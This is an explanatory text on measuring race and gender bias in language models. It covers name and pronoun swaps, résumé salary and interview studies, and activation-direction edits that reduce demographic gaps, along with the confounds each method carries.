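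An explicit statement of race or gender signals the group more clearly than a name does, but it isn't necessarily a better measure because, unlike a name, it also makes the group seem relevant. As Weeber and colleagues suggest, someone who writes "I am a woman" before asking about a salary may seem to want an answer that takes this into account.

### What a swap estimates

Let *f*(*t*, *a*) be the model's output for text *t* with cue *a*, such as the salary it suggests for a résumé with the name "Greg". The average effect of replacing *a* with *b* in *n* texts is

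(1/*n*) Σ [*f*(*t*ᵢ, *b*) − *f*(*t*ᵢ, *a*)]

Swapping a name or pronoun estimates the cue's effect on the output in the texts tested, including the effects of everything the model associates with the cue. If the model associates "Lakisha" with a race, a social class and a decade of birth, the estimate includes the effects of all three, as well as any effect of the name's rarity or how it is split into tokens.

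If a model's output changes when only the name is swapped, either the model is responding to the name or its output varies randomly between runs. A researcher can measure the random variation by repeating the same prompt. This test is enough for many practical decisions. If a hiring tool rejects Lakisha and accepts Emily on the same résumé, the company should fix the tool, whether the model reacted to race, class or both. The swap doesn't show that race alone caused the rejection, because the test didn't vary race while holding class fixed.

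Testing each part of a cue separately can narrow down what explains a result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

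But the male and female versions differed in more than names, titles and pronouns. They also contained stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. For 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues therefore combined each kind of name line with each kind of description. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

| Model | Male name line instead of female | Male-coded description instead of female-coded | Both |
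|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The name line accounts for 59% of the gap in DeepSeek and about a third in Llama and Mistral. In GPT-4o-mini, the whole gap seems to come from the descriptions. For the senior expert, the name line has a significant effect only in Llama. Without this second experiment, a reader could easily have attributed the full gap to the applicant's gender.

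The name line combines a first name, a surname, a title and pronouns, and "Mrs." also indicates that a woman is married. In the main experiment, using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." significantly changed the gap only in GPT-3.5, by about $450 to $570.

### From a name swap to a race direction

The surrounding text can matter as much as the name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on 111 real résumés and asked models whether to interview each applicant. All the prompts warned against bias. With simple prompts, four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. When the researchers added details about a company, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants.

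The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over four versions of the warning against bias, and reached 15 with particular versions. They consistently favoured Black and female applicants. By contrast, the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had favoured white applicants, and the models in Keita and colleagues' study had suggested higher salaries for men. The effects of race and gender therefore have no single size or direction across these settings.

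Karvonen and Marks also looked inside the open models. They computed race and gender directions by difference in means from a separate set of artificial texts, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length 1. They then moved every activation *v* to a neutral point along each direction *u*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*

Here *b* is halfway between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 1 and 3, every activation moves to 2, so the two groups no longer differ along *u*. This edit typically reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5.

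The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and the only signal of race was an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or at a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models again favoured the Black-coded applicants, and the edit removed most of the gap. This is better evidence for a race direction than results from more names would be, because two quite different cues evidently share something inside the model.

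But names and colleges may share more than race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige and region. An edit can also succeed when the direction doesn't represent only race. Suppose the first coordinate is race and the second is class. Changing a name shifts the model's vector by (1, 0.5), and changing a college shifts it by (1, 0.2). A direction computed from the names points along (1, 0.5), which is 27° away from race. Removing the difference between colleges along that direction leaves (0.12, −0.24). If the hiring decision depends only on the race coordinate, the gap shrinks by 88%. That may be good enough for someone who wants a fairer hiring tool, but the direction still mixes race with class.

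Combining several kinds of cue, as with the job titles and first names in the earlier example, could bring a researcher closer to isolating race, but only if the cues don't share a confound such as income.

Some questions don't require a race direction. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also uses 111 résumés with names that signal race and gender, but measures the model's response along a direction for expertise. If changing the name moves a résumé along that direction, the name has affected how the model represents the applicant's competence, whichever of the name's associations is responsible.

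### Pronouns

Unlike names, "he" and "she" carry almost no information about a person's class, religion or region, and one or the other applies to nearly everyone. Swapping pronouns therefore comes closer to changing only gender than swapping names does to changing only race, although the change still includes whatever the model associates with women and men.

The swap takes care because English pronouns don't match one to one. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her book" but to "him" in "I saw her", so a program has to parse the sentence. Swapping can also make a sentence unusual. If "He trimmed his beard" becomes "She trimmed her beard", the model may respond to the surprise as well as to the gender. These effects cancel only if the texts include equally surprising sentences in the other direction, such as one about a pregnant man.

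On résumés, pronouns often appear next to a first name. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes automatic edits that change "(He/him)" to "(She/her)", replace "Geoffrey" with "Gabrielle", or add a word, as in "male Director of Information Technology". Changing only the pronouns after "Geoffrey" would suggest a transgender woman, but changing the name too brings back the problems with names. Adding "male" makes the text odd, because hardly anyone writes "male Director" on a résumé.

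Swapping "he" and "she" covers only two genders. "They" can refer to a non-binary person, but also to several people or to someone whose gender the writer doesn't know. Non-binary gender is no easier to signal with names. *Moral Safety in LLMs* notes that there is no established list of non-binary names that also signal race, and it uses names such as Riley and Quinn, which are also common among women and men. Weeber and colleagues used similar names but called the group "unisex" instead of non-binary. They found no significant gender differences with names, but when they indicated gender through explicit statements and earlier conversations, the results for non-binary people differed strongly from those for men, women or both in six of eight tasks.

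A direction computed from "he" and "she" cannot properly represent non-binary people. Placing them halfway between men and women is an assumption that the model's vectors may not match. If the average vectors for the three groups form a triangle rather than a line, describing the differences among them takes two directions.
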